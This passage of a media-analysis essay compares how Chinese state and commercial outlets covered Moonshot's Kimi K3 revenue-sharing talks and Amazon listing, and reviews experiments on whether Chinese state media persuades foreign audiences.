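Few companies can run K3 themselves, so the paid use ends up on the clouds. The model's quality also matters. 字母榜 argued that a low price only compensates for weakness when a model is much worse than its rivals, but becomes a real reason to buy once the models are similar in quality. A company that uses billions of tokens a day can save a lot if the price is a few dollars lower per million tokens.

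字母榜 examined who makes money when a model's weights are free. A cloud company charges its customers by the token. A specialised host can earn more by getting more work out of each chip, and an application company can package the model as a coding or search tool and charge for that too. Use of the model may grow quickly while the company that trained it receives little of the income.

Chinese developers have responded in different ways, according to the same analysis. DeepSeek lets others sell access to its V3 models without taking a share, and earns money from its own service. Zhipu concentrates on selling its models itself, through subscriptions, token charges and dedicated installations for companies. Moonshot and Alibaba want a share of what others earn. Alibaba's plan could also cover large commercial users who run the next Qwen model on their own machines, whereas Moonshot's K3 licence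 exempts companies that use the model only internally.

The House committees wrote in November that the "monetization phase" of a Chinese national strategy had begun. Two of the four developers that 字母榜 compared were moving toward monetization, but DeepSeek was still letting others profit from its V3 models without paying. That looks more like companies trying different business models than a coordinated switch, although a government could encourage open releases without dictating how each company makes money.

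字母榜 also pointed out that Chinese models had been on American corporate platforms since at least February 2025, when IBM added two models based on DeepSeek-R1 to watsonx.ai, its AI platform for businesses. In August 2026 IBM signed a multi-year deal worth $240 million with Together AI to build computing clusters on IBM's cloud. Together's catalogue includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but it sells other models too, so the deal is weaker evidence of demand for Chinese AI than its size suggests. Readers of 字母榜 could still see that Chinese models were already in the American market and that only the payment would be new, whereas Tian had told Global Times's readers that American buyers had yet to cast their first vote.

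The two articles also describe dependence differently. 字母榜 wrote that Chinese companies need American clouds, which are starting to need Chinese models. It gave examples such as ByteDance and the clothing retailer Shein, which rely on Microsoft for their business abroad. Citing Reuters, it added that helping Chinese companies expand overseas had become Microsoft's largest China-related business. This is hard to reconcile with the story of self-reliance at the end of the Global Times article.

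字母榜 declined to predict whether the 30% revenue share would happen, and thought it "too early" to conclude that Chinese developers could turn demand into bargaining power. It clearly hoped they would. It described Chinese models as a group making its way into a guarded market, and thought that any revenue share, even one below 30%, would open a new stage for all of them.

字母榜 drops the subject of policy after its opening paragraphs. It discusses only commercial obstacles and never considers whether sanctions might end the talks or stop the payments, which is a large gap in its analysis. The Global Times article has the same gap, though it contains far more about Washington.

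### A state magazine that asked about bargaining power

At 8:55 am on 1 September, People's Daily Online reposted the Global Times article for its English readers. Less than three hours later, 凤凰网 carried a different account in Chinese, *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), from China Newsweek. In the headline, Yang Zhilin wants to "settle accounts" with the American giants, but the article is about accounting, not revenge. China Newsweek is also state media, since it belongs to the state-run China News Service.

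The magazine contradicted Tian in the third paragraph of its article. It wrote that Chinese models on American clouds are not rare, giving DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Kimi K2 as examples. The change was the requirement that the host pay the developer a share of its sales, which the earlier licences generally didn't include.

Its only quoted expert, the angel investor and AI specialist Guo Tao, was also much less impressed by Moonshot's position than Liu, who had said that the talks proved K3's "irreplaceable value". Guo thought 30% was high for this kind of deal and more likely to be Moonshot's upper limit than the final figure. He expected the big clouds to have a clear advantage in a long-term partnership because they have chips, sales channels, customers and plenty of substitute models.

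Guo's reasoning is easier to follow than Liu's because he says what the two sides could argue about. If a customer spends $100 on K3 through Amazon and Moonshot takes 30% of the bill, Moonshot gets $30. If the contract lets Amazon first deduct, say, $60 for chips and data traffic, Moonshot takes 30% of the remaining $40 and gets $12. Guo called the choice of base a central point of contention, and readers can learn little from the headline figure without knowing what it is a percentage of.

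China Newsweek did credit Moonshot with some bargaining power. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's overall index and first in one of its tests of AI agents. A cloud company also has reasons to accept a smaller margin on a popular model, since customers who come for it may also buy storage, databases and security. If a customer spent $300 on those services and $100 on K3, a $30 payment to Moonshot would be only 7.5% of the total bill. That calculation favours Moonshot only if the customer comes or stays because of K3. The magazine compared the large clouds to supermarkets for models, where customers can switch according to the task, and concluded that the revenue split would depend on which side needed the other more.

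Unlike Global Times, China Newsweek didn't mention Bessent, Kratsios, the blacklist, distillation or the Nvidia chips. Its readers learned more than Global Times's about how a deal would work, but nothing about the American threats that could prevent one. A sanction that blocks payments would matter more to Moonshot than whether its share was 20% or 30%, though China Newsweek may have considered the accusations outside the scope of a piece on contract terms.

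| Article | Main question | Earlier Chinese models on US platforms | American accusations | Prospects for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, 26 August | How will the companies divide the money? | Not mentioned | Distillation and the blacklist threat, with Moonshot's denial | Uncertain |
| 字母榜, 31 August | Why would clouds pay for an open model? | Mentioned | Distillation, chips and the blacklist threat, with the denial | Too early to say |
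| Global Times, 31 August | What do the talks reveal about Washington? | Not mentioned | The same, and called groundless | Not assessed |
| China Newsweek, 1 September | Which side needs the other more? | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Very difficult |

The intended audience may explain more of the difference between the two state-owned publications than their ownership does. China Newsweek wrote for Chinese readers interested in business, while the rift argument appeared in English and then in Spanish, on sites meant for foreigners. Genre doesn't explain the difference, because Global Times also ran the rift article as business news, in its economy section. Still, these articles are too few to show that state media gave the two audiences different messages, and Global Times had published its July editorial on K3 in both Chinese and English.

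### Rent and taxes

The commercial press also overstated the story. On 2 September the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) ran a contributed article by Niu Jinpeng (牛金鹏) headlined *微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！* (2026). The headline says that the three cloud giants "now have to pay Kimi a model tax", although none of them had publicly agreed to pay anything. This is less accurate than the Global Times headline, which at least said that the companies were in talks.

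In a subheading, though, Niu is more candid than much of the state coverage, writing that open source is not charity and comparing it to filling a pond in order to raise fish. Two days earlier, Tencent Tech had similarly written that the main task for Chinese open models abroad over the past year had been to get developers using them, and that Moonshot was now trying to turn that use into a right to charge. In July, state media had praised the same openness as a gift to developers everywhere. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can give away something useful and hope to profit from it later, but the commercial one better prepared readers for the licence.

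Tencent Tech also noticed a possible effect on prices. Together AI and the American host Modal charged about the same for K3 as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean and a few others charged slightly less, even though independent hosts have different chips, software and costs. Tencent Tech found no evidence that Moonshot had imposed a common price. The hosts may have copied Moonshot's price, which customers already knew. But if revenue-sharing contracts did keep prices up, American customers would lose some of the benefit that Global Times's experts attributed to K3.

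Yicai covered Moonshot mainly as a business. The headlines listed beneath its September report on Amazon are about Moonshot's shortage of computing power, a new funding round, and a shop it was about to open on the shopping site Tmall. Yicai also covered the politics. In a 25 July headline, it described the American dispute over open weights as essentially a struggle for control of AI technology, and asked why OpenAI and Anthropic were silent. (OpenAI later signed the industry letter.) Global Times's article describes a similar dispute, but Yicai's headline presents it as one between American companies.

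### Amazon lists K3

At 2:25 pm on 21 September, 钛媒体 reported in *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that Amazon had recently announced the addition of K3 to Bedrock, where business developers around the world could now use it. It said the revenue sharing between Moonshot and overseas clouds, previously a rumour, had formally taken effect.

Yicai's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) followed 11 minutes later, and 财闻's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3 ，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) appeared on the portal China.com 18 minutes after that. The three texts are nearly identical, down to the order of the sentences. 财闻 used 钛媒体's headline and added one sentence about Bedrock. Yicai credited its own reporter and wrote that "Yicai has learned" that the clouds would share revenue with Moonshot, where the others wrote "it is understood". All three outlets most likely worked from one text, perhaps supplied by somebody involved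 in the deal, so their reports should count as one source, not three separate confirmations, until there is better evidence.

That source is good enough for the listing itself, because customers can check Amazon's catalogue and a false report would have been easy to expose. The listing was also less new than the headlines suggest, since AWS already offered two earlier Kimi models. The payment was new, but the evidence for it is much weaker, and none of the three items quotes Amazon or Moonshot on it.

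The K3 licence provides some indirect evidence, because it required Amazon to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. The two must have signed one unless Amazon ignored the licence, which would be a strange risk for a company of its size. Moonshot had been asking for a share of revenue and probably got one, but a fixed fee or an agreement to charge nothing for an initial period would also have satisfied the licence.

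Nobody had confirmed how much revenue Amazon would share, if any. The three items say only that the sharing is based on how much customers use the model, which could mean a percentage of sales or a set payment for each million tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, 30% comes to $4.50. If Amazon cut the price to $12, Moonshot's 30% would fall to $3.60, while a set payment of $4.50 would stay the same. The items also don't mention who could see which data or how anyone would audit the token counts, the other two matters that Reuters had described as unresolved in August.

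The listing doesn't settle whether Guo or Liu had judged Moonshot's strength correctly, because that depends on the size of the share. Meanwhile, Amazon's alternatives were still improving. On the afternoon the listing was reported, the page carrying 财闻's item also linked to news that Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese developer StepFun, had risen to second among the world's open models on Artificial Analysis's index.

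### One cloud or three?

钛媒体 and 财闻 also claimed that a Chinese AI company was, for the first time, supplying its model to "the world's three largest cloud companies" under revenue sharing. Their own reports don't support this larger claim, since they name one listing on one of the three clouds and describe Moonshot as still "advancing" such partnerships with several overseas companies. Yicai printed nearly everything else but left that sentence out.

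Reuters had suggested in August that this would be the first big pact of its kind with a major American cloud company. That narrower claim could be true. One contract with Amazon would be enough, if it includes a share of revenue and the sums are large.

Neither report says that Microsoft or Google had reached an agreement. Microsoft's customers could already get K3 through Fireworks, so finding K3 in Microsoft's catalogue would not by itself show that Microsoft had signed with Moonshot. For Google, the reports contain only the general reference to several overseas clouds.

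All three items also report that K3 was available on Alibaba Cloud's model platform, under what they call a similar arrangement. 钛媒体 wrote that this listing came before Amazon's. The deal complicates the idea that Moonshot's terms were a test of America, because it suggests that Moonshot was asking large hosts to pay whatever country they came from. But Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, so its consent is weaker evidence of market demand than Amazon's.

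None of the September items mentions Washington, the accusations or a rift. 财闻 described Bedrock as an important sales channel for Anthropic but didn't add that American officials had accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic to build K3. Amazon was now offering both companies' models to the same customers. This supported the argument that American business was disregarding the government's warnings better than the early talks Global Times had used in August, because Amazon had gone ahead after two months of public threats. Three short business items are not enough to tell whether state media later made that argument.

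## Does coverage of this kind persuade foreign readers?

Chinese state media can change foreigners' opinions, at least long enough to show up in a survey, but not always in the direction Beijing would want. In an experiment across 19 countries, a pair of Chinese state videos made people far more likely to prefer China's political system to America's. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, Americans who had state media in their video feeds came to like China less. Neither experiment used newspaper articles or asked about AI policy, so both are only indirect evidence of how readers responded to the Global Times article.

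### The 19-country experiment

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared real messages that the Chinese and American governments send abroad. A team member also described the work in The Diplomat (*China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally*, 2024). The researchers first analysed more than 20,000 items from the two countries' state outlets to identify their usual messages to foreigners. The Chinese political videos showed, for example, the national legislature responding to popular demands, while the economic videos showed rising prosperity and new infrastructure. The American videos promoted civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship. According to the news site Domino Theory, the Chinese clips came from the state broadcaster CGTN and the American ones from Voice of America and its sister networks.

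In 2022 the team surveyed 6,276 people in local languages. One group watched two Chinese videos, another watched two American videos, and a third watched one of each. A control group watched two nature videos. Respondents then rated their preference between the Chinese and American political models on a six-point scale, and did the same for the economic models. They also judged how democratic each government was and how well it performed on issues such as growth and stability.

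| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model | Preferred China's economic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| One Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |
| Two Chinese | 54% | 58% |

Despite the rise from 16% to 54%, the average respondent went only from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, according to the paper's abstract. The percentages count even someone who moves a single step across the middle of the scale as having changed sides.

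Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, a summary for the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the American videos raised preference for the American political model by 8 percentage points, while the Chinese videos raised preference for the Chinese model by 38. But the American videos had less room to change opinion. If everyone had to pick a side, as a six-point scale normally requires, 84% of people already preferred the American model. The American videos then shifted half of the remaining 16%, and the Chinese videos shifted 45% of the 84%. By that measure, the two countries' messages were about equally persuasive on politics. America's head start may also explain why opinion still moved towards China among people who saw one video from each side.

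People following the K3 story could easily find other accounts of it, so that mixed group is the closest match to them. The group's preference for China's political model rose by 16 points, less than half the gain among people who saw only Chinese videos. Some of the difference may be because the mixed group watched one Chinese video instead of two.

The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and much less well in Europe and North America. The Diplomat reports that people in Australia, Canada, Spain and Britain who saw both sides still preferred China's models overall, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 32% for all 19 countries. The survey did not include the United States.

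Many respondents also knew little about China. In the group that watched nature videos, 43% believed that China had a democratic political system, and 48% believed that its citizens had the right to free speech. Two introductory videos could plausibly change the views of people who had thought little about the subject, but they would probably have less effect on an American technology executive who already had opinions about Chinese AI.

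### When Americans scroll past state media

For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos from Chinese state media, others included videos from influencers who portray China favourably, and the rest had no videos about China. A fifth of the participants had to watch whatever appeared, while the rest could skip videos, as on TikTok.

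Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that both kinds of Chinese content would make people more favourable to China. The influencers' videos did, but state media lowered favourability among people who were free to skip it. The decline was similar in size among people who had to watch, but that group was much smaller and the result could have been due to chance. State media also left participants angrier and did not improve their opinion of China's economy or political system.

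The changes were modest. On a four-point scale, each minute of state media watched lowered favourability by about 0.05, while each minute of influencer videos raised it by about 0.1. Neither affected whether participants would sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre. The researchers don't know how long the changes lasted.

The subject of the videos seems to have mattered. The influencer videos with the largest positive effects mostly showed modern Chinese cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state videos with the largest negative effects criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, and two of them showed the Chinese Foreign Ministry attacking American policies. These rankings are less certain than the overall result, because each participant saw several videos and one video could affect the reaction to the next.

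Participants who saw state media became more supportive of trade and security cooperation with China, as Beijing would have wanted, even though they came to like the country less. The finding is fragile because it does not hold up under all of the researchers' statistical corrections. Still, it bears on the K3 story more than most of the other findings, because an American could dislike China and still conclude that Microsoft should be free to sell a Chinese model.

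### Who chooses to read it

A forced-exposure experiment measures how a message affects people who are made to see it. Outside the laboratory, most people never see the message, and those who do differ from those who don't. If an article would persuade 200 of 1,000 people made to read it, but only 20 open it and 15 of those already agree with it, it can persuade at most five. Incerti and colleagues cite research by Naoki Egami and others that found this pattern for CGTN. Few people chose to watch it, those who did already viewed China favourably, and the people it would have persuaded most were the least likely to choose it.

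Participants on the TikTok copy watched an average of 27% of each state media video, about the same as for the influencers' videos and more than the 20% they watched of popular entertainment videos. But the researchers had put the state videos into the feed, and opening a Chinese newspaper's website takes more interest in China than continuing to watch a video that is already playing.

Fan, Pan and Sheng (2023), in *Strategies of Chinese State Media on Twitter*, tracked the accounts of CGTN, Xinhua, People's Daily and China Daily from 2013 to 2020. All four gained followers, and the researchers found little evidence that fake accounts explained the growth. By 2020 People's Daily had about seven million followers, and CGTN had more than Qatar's Al Jazeera or Russia's state broadcaster RT. The study did not cover Global Times. Follower counts are also weak evidence of readership, since people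 can follow an account without opening its articles.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found, however, that the biggest state outlets other than Xinhua had not gained a noticeable share of the audience in most countries. On TikTok, Incerti and colleagues found that about 5% of state media videos had reached 2.5 million views, compared with 10% of videos by pro-China influencers. An occasional state media video can therefore reach a large audience even if the outlet has few regular viewers.

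People who read a slanted news source regularly may respond differently from people who see one item. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, tested this during Taiwan's presidential election of January 2020. Kao gave participants incentives to spend two weeks reading political news on a special website. The news came from The China Times, a Taiwanese media group whose owner has large business interests in China. Kao sent participants daily reminders and tracked their browsing to check that they read it. A comparison group read the same company's entertainment news.

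Among participants who had not intended to vote for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing favoured, 15.9% measurably shifted their preference. They did not necessarily all vote for Han, who lost with 38.6% of the vote. The effect came mainly from people who supported no party or were already friendly to China. Among people sceptical of China, the coverage tended to worsen attitudes towards it.

Kao's experiment comes closer to ordinary news reading than the two video experiments, but it concerned a familiar local outlet and an election that dominated the news. A foreigner who came across one Global Times article about K3 had much less exposure, while a regular reader of the paper had been seeing the same few frames since July.

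### State labels and borrowed voices

Labelling a message as coming from the Chinese state does not stop it from persuading people. The Chinese videos in the 19-country experiment were clearly labelled and still changed opinion substantially. The experiment couldn't measure how much more they would have changed it without labels, because every group that saw Chinese videos saw the labels. Incerti and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message either. They think influencers may be more credible because they have no open tie to the state, but the influencers also made more cheerful videos.

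A source label helps only readers who recognise the name. The state broadcaster CCTV renamed its international service CGTN, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the new name may have obscured its link to the state. CGTN then gained more followers than the other three outlets, but it also carried fewer of the government's preferred narratives about China and was less relentlessly positive, so the name may not have been the reason. People's Daily Online credited its copy of the August article to "Global Times", a label that is adequate for China specialists but almost useless to other readers because it does not mention China or the Communist Party.

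State media can also gain credibility by featuring people from outside the state. Incerti and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Chinese influencers and American or European ones, although earlier research had found that compatriots persuade people more easily. This gives some reason to doubt that Tian Feng and Liu Gang were less persuasive merely because they are Chinese. But none of these experiments tested quoted experts, and results for influencers whom people watch for entertainment are weak evidence about economists quoted in business stories.

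The August article's most persuasive outside sources were probably Reuters, the independent evaluators of K3 and the American start-ups, because they had no reason to help Beijing. A sceptical reader could dismiss Tian and Liu and still believe these sources.

### The August article and its readers

If the TikTok results carry over to text, American readers would have found the first half of the article more convincing than the second, which might have annoyed them. The first half described K3's performance and price, and resembles the videos about electric cars and new cities, which improved opinions of China when influencers made them. The second half attacked American motives and closed with a statement from the Foreign Ministry, and resembles the state videos that hurt opinions of China most.

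Readers in Africa or Latin America may have been more receptive. The 19-country experiment suggests that they respond well to evidence that China delivers economic results, and a cheap model that competes with the best American ones is such evidence. But the respondents were comparing systems of government, and a reader can decide that K3 is good value without changing their mind about the Communist Party.

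The article's effect also depends on what readers would have believed without it. English speakers could learn of the talks from Reuters on 26 August. A day later, China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) summarised the story for people who follow the Chinese economy. It kept Reuters's remark about Moonshot's usual terms, which Global Times left out. Readers could conclude from these reports, without help from state media, that Chinese models were gaining ground in America. The beliefs Global Times could add were that the accusations against Moonshot were groundless and that Washington's policy was only a "narrative". These were the weakest parts of its argument and the most likely to put off readers who distrusted China.

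Foreign outlets do not seem to have repeated the article's claim of a rift, although a few searches could easily miss a small website or social media post. A similar phrase in a foreign newspaper would be weak evidence of Global Times's influence, because Il Sole 24 Ore had used one first. Sputnik did, however, pick up Global Times's July article on a possible American ban.

When independent outlets repeat a Chinese state frame, they may warn readers that the view is Beijing's. In July, Li explained Beijing's containment argument about Kimi K3 to Digitimes readers under a headline about why Beijing "sees" an American campaign, and described China as "framing" the allegations.
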